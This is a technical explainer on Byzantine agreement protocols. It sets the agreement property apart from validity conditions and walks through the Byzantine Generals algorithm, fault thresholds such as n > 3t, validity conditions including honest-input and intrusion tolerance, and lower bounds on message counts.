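# Agreement versus validity in Byzantine consensus

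## What a Byzantine agreement protocol promises

A Byzantine agreement protocol is a set of rules by which several computers that communicate only by messages settle on one value, even if some of them malfunction in arbitrary ways. The value might be the time, a sensor reading, or the next transaction. Engineers use these protocols in flight control, replicated databases, and blockchains, where a single computer is too unreliable and the group that replaces it must act as one machine.

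Each participating computer is a node. An honest node sends the messages the protocol requires, passes on what it received unaltered, and decides according to the protocol's rules. A faulty, or Byzantine, node may do anything. It may stop, send nonsense, or send different values to different neighbours, and the last of these causes most of the difficulty. The number of nodes is n, and the largest number of faulty nodes the designers planned for is t. The value of t is an assumption that the protocol does not check while it runs, and if more than t nodes are faulty, the guarantees no longer hold.

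"Honest" here means only that a node follows the protocol. A node that reads an iced-up airspeed sensor and faithfully reports the wrong speed to everyone is still honest. Many papers, including *On the Validity of Consensus (Extended Version)* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023), would call that node "correct". This usage is harmless inside a proof, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know whether the value the nodes decide is true.

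### What the nodes can assume about time

Whether the nodes can reach agreement depends on how long messages may take to arrive. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) sets out the three models that most later work uses.

In a synchronous network there is a fixed, known limit on how long a message takes to arrive, and another on how much faster one processor can run than its neighbour. A node that has waited past the limit can conclude that the sender failed. An asynchronous network has no such limits, so silence is ambiguous: the sender may have crashed, or its message may still be on the way. Earlier work that Dwork and colleagues build on had proved that no deterministic protocol can then tolerate even one node that simply stops. (Protocols that flip coins get round this, at the price of no longer guaranteeing a decision with certainty.)

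Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony. In one version, message delay has an upper limit, but its value is unknown. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, which Dwork and colleagues call the global stabilization time. Before that moment, there is no limit on how late messages can be.

Under the second version of partial synchrony, a sound protocol must keep honest nodes consistent however long the delays get. If two honest nodes could decide differently while the network was unreliable, they would do so at some finite time, and the network might stabilize just afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a run that the model allows. Delays can still stall the protocol, because nodes may be unable to decide until the network recovers.

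### Agreement, termination, and a protocol that always outputs 0

Definitions of the consensus problem vary, but Civit and colleagues find two properties in all of them. Termination means that every honest node eventually decides. Agreement means that no two honest nodes decide different values.

In one trivial protocol, every honest node ignores its input and all messages and immediately outputs 0. All honest nodes therefore decide on the same value, but that value is 0 even when every node proposes 1. The protocol needs no messages, tolerates any number of faulty nodes, and works even in an asynchronous network. The impossibility result for asynchronous consensus does not apply to it, because that result concerns protocols whose output can vary with the inputs.

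Civit and colleagues call the always-0 protocol "vacuous", and it is the reason for a third property, validity. A validity condition specifies which decisions are admissible. They treat it as a function that takes an assignment of proposals to the honest nodes and returns a non-empty set of values that those nodes may decide. The always-0 protocol violates any condition that rules out 0 for some assignment. One common example is the condition that when all honest nodes propose the same value, they must decide that value.

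Agreement means the same thing across protocols, but validity conditions vary widely in strength. Someone who knows only that a system "reaches consensus" knows that its nodes finish and decide on the same value, but not how that value relates to what the nodes proposed.

### From flight computers to generals

The problem came out of aircraft engineering. In 1973, NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer that could control an aeroplane's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The machine took the same name, shortened to SIFT. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) explain in *SIFT* that NASA was studying aircraft with much smaller stability margins, which would save fuel but be safe only as long as computers kept adjusting the controls. The tolerable failure rate was too low to measure by testing,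 so the designers had to establish reliability by proof.

SIFT runs each task separately on several processors, and any processor that needs the result takes a vote, typically two out of three. To do this, the processors must keep their clocks roughly synchronized. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which read all three and reset itself to the middle reading. The argument was that, with a single bad clock, the middle reading either comes from a good clock or lies between the readings of two good clocks.

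The argument assumes that every clock receives the same bad reading. Suppose clock A reads 100 and clock B reads 102, while the broken clock C appears to A as 99 and to B as 103. (A degraded electrical pulse can cause this, because no two detectors are quite alike.) A receives 99 and 102, B receives 100 and 103, and each keeps its own value. Neither ever corrects itself, so the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues report that no rule for three clocks would prevent this, though four clocks can survive one arbitrary failure. They allowed for behaviour that looked "unrealistically malicious" because they could not estimate its probability and were unwilling to exclude anything they could not show to be improbable, not because they were concerned about sabotage.

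Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, turned the clock trouble into a general problem, interactive consistency. Each node p holds a private value, such as its clock time or its reading of a sensor. The nodes exchange messages, and each honest node then writes down a list with one entry for every node, such that:

1. all honest nodes write down exactly the same list;
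2. the entry for each honest node is that node's private value.

The entry for a faulty node can be any value, as long as all nonfaulty nodes record the same one, and they need not identify which nodes are faulty. Once their lists are identical, each can apply the same average or filter and get the same result. Lamport recalls in notes on the 1980 paper that, before it appeared, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

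The second requirement is that the list contain the private value each honest node holds, whether or not that value is accurate. If an honest node's sensor reads 40 knots too low, a protocol that achieves interactive consistency copies the low reading exactly into every honest node's list.

The military story arrived two years later. Lamport had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers, a puzzle about philosophers round a table, had brought to a problem he thought less important, and he concluded in notes on the generals paper that a story was the best way to get people to look. (The generals were Albanian until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians in the world outside Albania.)

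*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals around an enemy city who communicate by messenger, some of whom may be traitors. It sets two requirements. Condition A is that all loyal generals decide upon the same plan. Condition B is that a small number of traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan.

Condition A is agreement. Condition B is that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes condition B as hard to formalize, since that would require defining a bad plan, and instead considers how the generals decide. Each general observes the enemy and reports an opinion, and all of them combine the reports by the same robust method, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case, according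 to the paper, neither plan could be called bad.

So a "bad" plan means roughly one that goes against the clear opinion of the loyal generals. Preventing such plans is a reasonable goal, and a protocol can achieve it. But if every loyal general has underestimated the garrison, the vote will lead to a disastrous attack even without any interference from traitors.

### Four generals, one traitor

The generals can combine the same reports only if each report reaches all of them intact. Lamport and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to a single commander who sends an order to lieutenants. Condition IC1 requires all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order. Condition IC2 requires every loyal lieutenant to obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. To solve the full problem, the generals repeat this procedure, each taking a turn as commander to announce his own opinion.

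The first algorithm in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses oral messages, whose contents the sender controls completely. It assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that receivers can tell who sent each one and detect when one is missing. With four generals and at most one traitor, the algorithm has three steps.

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received.
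3. Each lieutenant now holds three reports, one directly from the commander and two relayed, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, or an order is missing, the default is to retreat.

In one scenario, Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The loyal commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 tells the others he heard "retreat". In a second scenario, the commander is the only traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2.

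| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Hears from commander | Hears from the other lieutenants | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
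| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

When the traitor is a lieutenant, the algorithm recovers the order the loyal commander sent, because each loyal lieutenant holds two correct copies of it and one false one, and takes the majority.

With a traitorous commander, the lieutenants also end up unanimous. Because the commander is the one traitor allowed, all three lieutenants relay truthfully and hold the same three reports, so any fixed rule gives them the same answer. But there was no right order to find. Lieutenant 2 attacks although the commander told him to retreat, and he is no more or less mistaken than his colleagues. The commander can still determine which action they agree on, since all three would have retreated if he had sent "retreat" to two of them instead of one.

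The lieutenants can even agree on an order that nobody gave. If the orders are attack times and the commander sends three different ones, there is no majority and all three lieutenants retreat. IC1 holds, and IC2 does not apply because the commander is not loyal. Not every lieutenant learns that the commander is the traitor. In the table's second case, Lieutenant 2 can work it out because both colleagues contradict the order he received and at most one of them could be lying. Lieutenant 1 cannot, because one colleague confirms his order and the other contradicts it, which is also what he would hear if the commander were loyal and the colleague who contradicted him were lying.

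### How many nodes, and what signatures change

To tolerate t traitors, the algorithm calls itself recursively. Each lieutenant passes on what he heard by acting as commander in a smaller version of the procedure that tolerates t − 1 traitors. This takes t + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows fast. For n generals, Lamport and colleagues give it as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − t − 1), which comes to 6 for four generals with one traitor and 120 for seven generals with two.

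The algorithm works whenever n exceeds 3t, and with oral messages no algorithm works otherwise. With three generals, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from his colleague cannot tell which of the two is lying. (Civit and colleagues later showed that, under partial synchrony, the same threshold decides whether a protocol can have any validity condition worth the name.)

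Signatures can relax the threshold. If each general signs his messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a traitor can still lie about his own order or refuse to relay messages, but he can no longer misquote anyone loyal. Suppose there are three generals, and the commander is a traitor who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. When the lieutenants exchange the orders they received, each has two contradictory orders signed by the commander. Both then know he is the traitor, and both apply the same rule to choose between the orders.

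The relief depends on the network. Dwork and colleagues tabulate the smallest n that can tolerate t faults, for t of at least 1:

| What a faulty node may do | Synchronous | Partially synchronous messages | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | any n ≥ t | 2t + 1 | impossible |
| Lose messages | any n ≥ t | 2t + 1 | impossible |
| Anything, but signatures are unforgeable | any n ≥ t | 3t + 1 | impossible |
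| Anything, without signatures | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 | impossible |

Signatures greatly reduce the number of nodes needed to tolerate a given number of faults when the nodes know how long to wait for a message. They do not reduce it under partial synchrony, because a node still cannot tell whether a silent neighbour is faulty or slow.

In the synchronous column, "any n" means that honest nodes can agree on what each node sent, however many of the others are faulty. If they then take a vote over those values, a value held by all n − t honest nodes wins only when those nodes are the majority. This requires n − t to be more than n/2, so n must be at least 2t + 1. That is probably why Lamport's notes on the 1980 paper give 2t + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures, although the algorithm in the paper has no such limit.

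He also complains there that engineers dismissed signatures as requiring too much computation. A signature that takes very little computation is enough to protect against random breakdowns, and real cryptography is needed only against an intelligent adversary. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the message is a number M smaller than P, where P is a power of two, and the signature is the remainder when M times a secret odd number is divided by P. A malfunctioning processor that does not hold the secret number has about one chance in P of producing the right signature.

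### A faulty input device

The closing pages of the 1982 paper discuss majority voting among processors. Voting assumes that all the non-faulty processors compute the same output, which they will if they start from the same input. But each input comes from one physical component, such as a radar, and a faulty component can send different values to different processors. Wiring all the processors to the same line does not solve this, because one processor may read a marginal voltage as 0 and another may read it as 1. Even a working clock can give two processors different values if they read it just as it changes.

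The input device acts as the commander, and the processors act as the lieutenants. IC1 then requires all non-faulty processors to use the same input value, and IC2 requires them to use the value the device supplied if the device is not faulty. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" states explicitly that a faulty device may still supply meaningless values, and that all the protocol can do is "guarantee that all processors use the same input value".

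Their remedy for bad values, which lies outside the protocol, is to install several devices, such as redundant radars. The processors must still agree on the redundant data, or each may work from a different version of it. When a device gives a range of readings because its value is changing, taking the median keeps the agreed value within that range, but the agreed value is then only as reasonable as the range.

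According to the passage, if the input unit is non-faulty and every processor uses its value, the processors "produce the correct output". This claims slightly more than the algorithm provides. The conclusion follows only if "non-faulty" includes measuring properly, and the exchange of messages doesn't test for that. An altimeter stuck at 3,000 feet that sends 3,000 to every processor sends the same messages as a working altimeter at 3,000 feet.

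### Matching, reflecting the inputs, and being true

Suppose four flight computers run an agreement protocol and all display 3,000 feet. People may take this as support for three different claims.

If the computers on an aircraft run a Byzantine agreement protocol and output an altitude of 3,000 feet, agreement guarantees that the honest computers' outputs match, provided that no more than t computers are faulty and the network behaves as the model assumes. Whether and how that output reflects what the honest computers proposed depends on the validity condition the designers chose. Neither agreement nor a validity condition about proposals guarantees that the aircraft is at 3,000 feet. For that, the honest inputs must also be reliable, which takes working sensors, sound data or competent judgement.

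Some of these claims can hold while others fail, in practice as well as in logic. The always-0 protocol gives outputs that match but don't depend on the inputs, and they are true if the answer happens to be 0. Four honest computers that all read the stuck altimeter give outputs that match and reflect every honest input but are false. Adding nodes does not by itself prevent this, because the bound t counts only nodes that break the rules, and a node can follow the rules with a false input. A system of 100 nodes built to withstand 33 faulty ones can have no faulty nodes and still decide unanimously on a false value.

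## Tying the decision to what honest nodes proposed

A designer who wants the decision to depend on the honest nodes' proposals must specify a rule for how it does. The literature contains many such rules, called validity conditions. Civit and colleagues express these conditions in one form, so that a single proof can cover them all.

### Validity as a function

An assignment lists the honest nodes in a run and what each one proposed. With n = 4 and t = 1, the assignment [(1, A), (2, A), (3, B)] describes a run in which nodes 1, 2 and 3 are honest and node 4 is faulty. Since at most t nodes are faulty, every assignment has between n − t and n entries.

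Written as a function val, a validity condition gives each assignment c its set of admissible decisions, val(c). A protocol satisfies the condition if, in every run, the honest nodes decide only values in val(c), where c is the assignment for that run. Three common conditions look like this:

- Weak validity: val(c) = {v} if c contains all n nodes and they all propose v. Otherwise val(c) contains every value.
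- Strong validity: val(c) = {v} if all the nodes in c propose v. Otherwise val(c) contains every value.
- Honest-input validity: val(c) is the set of values that at least one node in c proposes.

Intrusion tolerance relaxes honest-input validity by also letting the nodes decide a special symbol, ⊥, which stands for "no decision". *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) treats intrusion tolerance as an addition to strong validity. Together, the two give val(c) = {v} if all the nodes in c propose v. Otherwise, val(c) consists of the honest proposals and ⊥.

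The faulty nodes' proposals do not appear in c. A faulty node may tell each neighbour something different, so there may be no single value to record.

A condition is trivial if some value is admissible for every assignment, so that a protocol like always-0 satisfies it. Non-triviality means only that the admissible decisions depend in some way on the inputs. Constantinescu and colleagues construct a non-trivial condition that nobody would want, under which honest nodes that all propose v may decide anything except v. No value is admissible for every assignment, because each value is ruled out when all honest nodes propose it.

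### One faulty proposal under four conditions

Suppose n = 4 and t = 1. The honest nodes propose A, A and B, and the faulty node tells everyone it proposes C. May the honest nodes decide C?

| Condition | Honest A, A, B; faulty C | Honest A, A, A; faulty C | All four honest, all propose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | anything, including C | anything, including C | A |
| Strong validity | anything, including C | A | A |
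| Strong validity with intrusion tolerance | A, B or ⊥ | A | A |
| Honest-input validity | A or B | A | A |

Weak validity permits C because one node is faulty, and the condition applies only when every node is honest. Strong validity also permits C, because the honest nodes disagree. Both conditions would equally permit a value D that no node proposed.

With only two possible values, strong validity and honest-input validity are the same condition. If no honest node proposed the decided bit, they all proposed the other one, and strong validity would have required the nodes to decide on that one. With three or more values the conditions differ, and the difference matters most when honest nodes rarely propose exactly the same value. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of nodes trying to agree on the temperature of a room. Small measurement errors make the honest readings differ,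 and strong validity then allows the nodes to adopt a faulty node's reading. Range validity, covered in a later section, fixes this for numbers. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts describes a similar problem in replicated databases and blockchains, where honest nodes almost never see exactly the same client requests in the same order.

To agree on a number, nodes can run a separate yes/no agreement on each of its binary digits, but this popular shortcut can produce a value that no node proposed. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes the method, shows that it satisfies strong validity, and warns that the result may not match any honest node's input. Suppose three honest nodes propose 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. In each position, two of the three have a 1. If a single faulty node also backs 1 each time, the nodes decide 111, or 7, which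 is higher than any honest proposal.

The meaning of "strong validity" varies between papers, so readers should check each paper's definition. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) uses plain "validity" for the condition called strong validity here, and keeps "strong validity" for the rule that the decision must be an honest node's input. Xu, Li and colleagues use "strong" in the same way in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (2023), following Gil Neiger, who called the problem "strong consensus" in the 1990s. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a 2011 textbook by Cachin, Guerraoui and Rodrigues uses "strong validity" for a rule that allows either an honest input or a default value. A protocol documented as "strongly valid" therefore may or may not rule out C in the example above.

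### A silent node may only be slow

The table lists the decisions each definition allows. Under partial synchrony, a protocol usually has fewer options, because the honest nodes do not know which assignment they are in.

Under strong validity, any decision is admissible if nodes 1, 2 and 3 are honest and propose A, A and B, while node 4 is faulty and silent. But node 1 has to decide without hearing from node 4, since waiting for a dead node would violate termination. The same messages could also reach node 1 if node 4 were honest, had proposed A and had a slow connection, while node 3 was faulty but had followed the protocol so far. The honest proposals would then be A, A and A, and only A would be admissible. Node 1 cannot tell these two cases apart, so it has to decide A in both.

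Civit and colleagues turn this into a general lemma. They call two assignments similar if the assignments share at least one node and every shared node has the same proposal in both. For example, [(1, A), (2, A), (3, B)] and [(1, A), (2, A), (4, A)] are similar because nodes 1 and 2 propose A in each. Their canonical similarity lemma concerns runs in which the faulty nodes send nothing. If the assignment in such a run is c, the decision must be admissible for c and for every assignment similar to c.

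The proof rewrites the history of the run. Let c′ be an assignment similar to c, and let P be a node in both.

1. Run the protocol with assignment c and silent faulty nodes until P decides some value v.
2. Now suppose that c′ was the true assignment all along. The nodes in c that are missing from c′ were faulty, although they followed the protocol up to this point. The nodes in c′ that had stayed silent were honest but slow, and they now start up with the proposals that c′ gives them.
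3. Let the network stabilize only after that, as partial synchrony allows.

P receives the same messages in both versions, so it decides v in both. If v were not admissible for c′, the protocol would violate its validity condition. The argument does not depend on the sizes of n and t.

### Why n must exceed 3t for any condition worth having

Civit and colleagues prove that, under partial synchrony with n ≤ 3t, a protocol can satisfy only trivial validity conditions. Weakening the validity condition therefore does not let a protocol tolerate more faults than the usual threshold allows, unless the condition becomes trivial. The smallest case, with three nodes and one fault, is enough to show why.

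1. Nodes 1 and 2 are honest and both propose 0. Node 3 is faulty and silent. Nodes 1 and 2 have to decide eventually, and they decide some value x.
2. In a different run, nodes 2 and 3 are honest, with any proposals at all, and node 1 is faulty and silent. They decide some value y.
3. Now merge the two runs. Node 2 is faulty. Towards node 1 it behaves as it did in step 1, and towards node 3 as it did in step 2. The network delays all messages between nodes 1 and 3. Node 1 sees the run from step 1 and decides x, while node 3 sees the run from step 2 and decides y. Both are honest, so agreement requires x = y. The proposals in step 2 were arbitrary, which means that they had no influence on the result.
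4. Let all three nodes be honest, with any proposals, but let node 1 be slow. Nodes 2 and 3 cannot distinguish this from step 2, so they decide x before node 1 wakes up. The value x is therefore admissible for every assignment that contains all three nodes.
5. Finally, take any assignment with only two honest nodes. Fill in the missing node with any proposal. The completed assignment is similar to the original one, and a run with the completed assignment can decide x, so by canonical similarity x is admissible for the original too.

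The value x is now admissible for every assignment, so the condition is trivial by definition. Weak validity is not trivial, because it requires 0 when three honest nodes propose 0 and 1 when they propose 1, so no single value is admissible in both cases.

The threshold comes from step 3, which requires every node common to the two groups to be faulty. Two groups of n − t nodes can share as few as n − 2t members, and n − 2t is at most t exactly when n ≤ 3t. With four nodes and one fault, any two groups of three share at least two nodes. At least one of those is honest and will not send conflicting messages to the two groups.

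Relaxing the network assumptions changes what a protocol can achieve more than relaxing validity does. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) replaces the adversary's control over delays with a random message schedule. Its protocol works with only two more nodes than there are faults. It always terminates and satisfies weak validity, but agreement holds only with high probability. The proof above needs an adversary who can selectively delay the messages between nodes 1 and 3 for as long as necessary, and whether a real network contains one depends on the deployment.

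### Choosing a decision from n − t proposals

When n exceeds 3t, some non-trivial conditions become achievable, and canonical similarity also points to which ones. Consider a run with exactly n − t honest nodes, where the rest are silent. The decision has to be admissible for every similar assignment, so at least one such value must exist, and the protocol must be able to find it. Civit and colleagues call this the similarity condition:

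There is a computable function Λ that takes any assignment c with n − t entries and returns a value admissible for every assignment similar to c.

For n > 3t, they prove that a protocol for a validity condition exists if and only if the condition passes this test. That a protocol needs Λ follows almost directly from the lemma. To show that Λ is also enough, they give a protocol called Universal, which works for any condition that passes. In the version with digital signatures, it goes as follows:

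1. Each node signs its proposal and sends it to all the others.
2. Each node waits until it has n − t signed proposals and makes a list of them, with the signatures as proof.
3. The nodes run an existing agreement protocol, Quad, on these lists. Quad accepts a list only if each proposal in it carries the right node's signature. All honest nodes end up with the same list.
4. Each node applies Λ to the list and decides the result.

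The list may contain up to t proposals from faulty nodes, and it may leave out up to t honest nodes that were slow. Signatures prevent anyone from altering an honest node's proposal, so every honest node on the list has the same proposal there as in the true assignment. Since n > 3t, the list always contains some honest nodes. The list and the true assignment are therefore similar, and Λ returns a value that is admissible for both.

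The function Λ is often simple. For weak validity, it can return any proposal on the list, because if all n nodes are honest and propose v, the list contains only v. For strong validity, it can return the most common proposal. If the honest nodes all propose the same value, that value appears at least n − 2t times on the list, which is more than t, while faulty nodes contribute at most t entries.

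In the example with honest proposals A, A and B and a faulty C, the agreed list has three entries. If it is A, A, B or A, A, C, the most common value is A. But if one of the nodes that proposed A is slow, the list is A, B, C, which is a tie. Any three of the four nodes include at least two from this list, and their proposals differ, so the three honest nodes cannot have been unanimous. Any decision therefore satisfies strong validity, and a tie-breaking rule may well select C, as in the table.

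When n ≤ 3t, passing the test does not guarantee that a protocol exists. Weak validity passes, but no protocol solves consensus with it, for the reason given in the previous proof.

### The price of an honest input

Honest-input validity would always exclude C. It passes the similarity test only if the number of nodes grows with the number of possible values. We can derive this requirement from the same list of n − t proposals.

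If a value A occurs at most t times on the list, every listed node that proposed it may be faulty, and the nodes missing from the list may be slow but honest nodes that proposed something else. In that case, no honest node proposed A, so A is not a safe decision. If A occurs at least t + 1 times, at least one honest node proposed it, so A is safe. Λ therefore exists exactly when every possible list contains some value at least t + 1 times.

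Let m be the number of possible values. If the list has more than mt entries, they cannot all fit into m values with t or fewer entries each, so some value has at least t + 1. If the list has mt entries or fewer, the proposals can spread out so that no value has more than t. The requirement is n − t > mt, or

n > (m + 1)t.

For m = 2 this is the familiar n > 3t. For m = 3 it already fails with four nodes and one fault. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 propose A, B and C, and nobody has heard from node 4. Every decision is wrong in some case that the nodes cannot rule out:

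| If the nodes decide | the faulty node may be | slow node 4 may have proposed | and the honest proposals are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B | B, C, B |
| B | 2 | C | A, C, C |
| C | 3 | A | A, B, A |

A fifth node would solve the problem. The nodes could then wait for four proposals, at least two of which must match because there are only three possible values.

A synchronous network slightly lowers the requirement, because a node can wait until it has heard from every honest node. In *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, Neiger (1993) showed that the number of honest processors this problem needs depends on the number of possible values, and modified two existing algorithms to solve it. Decentralized Thoughts gives the bound from the 1994 version of Neiger's work as n > max(3, m)t. It credits Fitzi and Garay with the asynchronous bound, which is the same (m + 1)t derived above for partial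 synchrony.

To prove the synchronous bound, suppose n = mt and divide the nodes into m groups of t, where each group proposes a different value. If all the nodes are honest, they decide one group's value, which we can take to be the first group's. Now suppose the first group is faulty but makes the same proposals and follows the protocol. The other nodes can't tell the difference, so they reach the same decision, although no honest node proposed that value. For some choice of faulty group, a randomized protocol fails with probability at least 1/m, because it must decide some group's value at least that often. Signatures don't help either, because the faulty nodes follow the protocol and don't need to forge anything.

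The smallest n for a few cases, without signatures in the synchronous columns, is:

| Possible values (m) | Synchronous, t = 1 | Partially synchronous, t = 1 | Synchronous, t = 5 | Partially synchronous, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 51 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,002 | 5,001 | 5,006 |

Under partial synchrony, 100 nodes that tolerate one fault can guarantee that they decide on an honest node's input as long as there are at most 98 possible values. If they must tolerate 10 faults, the limit drops to 8 values. If they must tolerate 33, which is the most that 100 nodes can tolerate under any non-trivial validity condition, the limit is two values, as in a yes/no question.

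In practice, this rules out free-text answers. A protocol checks whether values are identical, so two sentences that differ by a comma are different values. A ten-word answer with two acceptable words in each position can take 1,024 forms, so tolerating a single fault would require 1,026 nodes. If answers can be any length, m has no limit and no number of nodes is enough.

A designer can reduce m by giving the nodes a short list of answers to choose from, or by having each node translate its text into one of a few categories before proposing it. With categories, the guarantee that some honest node proposed the decision applies only to the category, not to any particular wording, and a bad translation can make an honest node propose a category that doesn't match its answer. Otherwise, the designer has to give up the guarantee and either use a different condition, such as external validity,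 where each decision must pass a fixed test, or let the nodes return no answer.

### Letting the nodes return no decision

The bound on m is for the worst case. In many runs, some value will have t + 1 supporters no matter how many values were possible. Honest-input validity needs the bound only because it requires the decision to be an honest input even when the proposals are scattered. Intrusion tolerance drops that requirement. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021) traces the idea to Mostéfaoui and Raynal and to Correia, Neves and Veríssimo. They required nodes never to decide a value that only faulty nodes proposed, and to return an error symbol when they cannot decide on a value.

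Given a list of n − t proposals, the rule returns the most common value if it occurs at least t + 1 times, and ⊥ otherwise. Any value other than ⊥ that the rule returns was proposed by at least one honest node. If all honest nodes propose the same value, the rule returns that value, because more than t entries on the list are theirs. This works for any number of possible values as long as n > 3t, and Decentralized Thoughts confirms that the relaxed condition needs no more nodes than ordinary agreement does.

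The designer gives up the guarantee of an answer, as the running example shows. The honest nodes propose A, A and B, and the faulty node proposes C. The nodes decide A if the list is A, A, B or A, A, C, but return ⊥ if it is A, B, C. Whether they reach an answer may therefore depend on whose message was late. With free text, honest nodes seldom produce identical strings, so ⊥ could easily be the usual outcome.

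Some protocols provide the same guarantee without first agreeing on a list. In *Extending Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Crusader Agreement* (2025), the nodes begin with a weaker procedure, crusader agreement, which leaves each honest node with either the same value v* or ⊥. They then run a yes/no agreement on whether to adopt v*. If the result is no, every honest node outputs ⊥. If it is yes, at least one honest node already had v*, and the protocol ensures that the others recover it. The crusader step is itself intrusion tolerant, so v* is always an honest node's input. When all honest nodes start with the same value, none obtains ⊥ from the crusader step, so none votes no, and they all output that value.

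⊥ is ambiguous if nodes can also propose it, for example to report that they have no answer. *Concurrent Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Expected-Constant Rounds, Revisited* (2023) points out that any other output must have come from an honest node, while an output of ⊥ guarantees nothing. It may mean that honest nodes had no answer, or that they had several and could not settle on one, so a system that treats ⊥ as "the group found nothing" would confuse the two cases.

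Defaults also help with a looser problem, in which honest nodes may decide up to k different values between them. Reiter and co-authors compared six validity conditions for this problem and found that allowing nodes to decide a default value when failures occur makes it solvable for most k, even with Byzantine faults, if only a minority of nodes are faulty.

### One honest supporter may be too few

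Honest-input validity allows the nodes to decide any value that an honest node proposed, even if most honest nodes proposed a different one. If 66 honest nodes propose A and one proposes B, the nodes may decide B, whereas a majority vote would choose A.

Xu and colleagues define voting validity, which requires the decision to be the value proposed by the largest number of honest nodes. Their example has ten nodes, three of them faulty. The seven honest nodes propose 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the decision should be 0. If the three faulty nodes all propose 1, each honest node counts five votes for 1 and three for 0. The honest nodes can't discount the false votes because they don't know which ones are false.

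The lead that the honest favourite needs depends on whether the network is synchronous. In a synchronous network, t faulty nodes can add t votes to the runner-up, and Xu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the right winner if the lead among honest nodes is t or less. In an asynchronous network, up to t slow nodes that support the favourite may also go unheard, and together with the t faulty votes this can wipe out a lead of 2t. Decentralized Thoughts reports the matching result from Fitzi and Garay that protocols cannot guarantee the favourite when its lead is 2t but can when it is 2t + 1.

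With n = 3t + 1 and t faulty nodes, there are only 2t + 1 honest nodes, so the favourite can lead by 2t + 1 only if they are unanimous, and strong validity already covers that case. A designer who wants the protocol to follow honest majorities that fall short of unanimity therefore needs more nodes than the minimum or has to plan for fewer faults. Xu and colleagues also propose a variant for safety-critical systems that gives up guaranteed termination so that the nodes output either the right winner or nothing.

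### What it costs in messages

Dolev and Reischuk showed that strong validity requires a number of messages proportional to t², but until recently nobody had proved the same for weak validity. Civit and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony, every non-trivial validity condition, however weak, has a worst case in which honest nodes send more than ⌈t/2⌉² messages. With 100 nodes and t = 33, that worst case is at least 290 messages, and with 10,000 nodes and t = 3,333, it is at least about 2.8 million.

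The reason is that a protocol with fewer messages would leave some node so isolated that it had to decide without hearing from anyone.

1. Put about t/2 of the nodes in a group, and make them faulty in a mild way. Each follows the protocol, except that it ignores the first t/2 messages it receives and sends nothing to the others in the group. All other nodes are honest.
2. Suppose the honest nodes send no more than (t/2)² messages in total. At least one node in the group, Q, then receives no more than t/2 of them and ignores them all.
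3. Change the story so that Q is honest, and the few nodes that would have sent it messages are faulty and leave it out. The number of faulty nodes is still at most t. Q now receives nothing, but has to terminate, so it decides some value q.
4. Because the condition is non-trivial, there is an assignment for which q is not admissible. This leads to a run in which Q is silent and the other honest nodes decide something other than q.
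5. Combine the two. Q is honest, but the network delays all messages to and from it. Q hears nothing and decides q, while the others take Q for a dead node and decide differently. Agreement fails.

The always-0 protocol escapes because of step 4. When one value is always admissible, a node can safely decide it alone.

*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023), a follow-up by Civit and several of the same colleagues, extends the bound to synchronous networks by showing that weak validity is the easiest non-trivial condition. Any protocol for another non-trivial condition can be converted into one for weak validity with no extra messages. The conversion uses two sets of proposals that lead to different decisions when every node is honest. A node with input 0 proposes its part of one set, a node with input 1 proposes its part of the other, and each node translates the decision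 back to 0 or 1. If weak validity takes on the order of t² messages, every other non-trivial condition therefore takes at least that many.

Universal nearly matches the lower bound. With signatures, its nodes send on the order of n² messages, which is the same order as t² when t is a fixed fraction of n. Choosing weak validity over a stronger condition that Universal can also satisfy therefore reduces the number of messages by at most a constant factor. The stronger condition may require more nodes, however, as the bound for honest-input validity shows.

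The message count covers only what honest nodes send after the network stabilizes, and it doesn't account for message length. Each of Universal's messages may carry a list of n − t signed proposals, so the total amount of data grows with n³. Civit and colleagues have a version that reduces this to about n² log n, but its running time is exponential. They leave open whether a protocol can reach n² messages without signatures.

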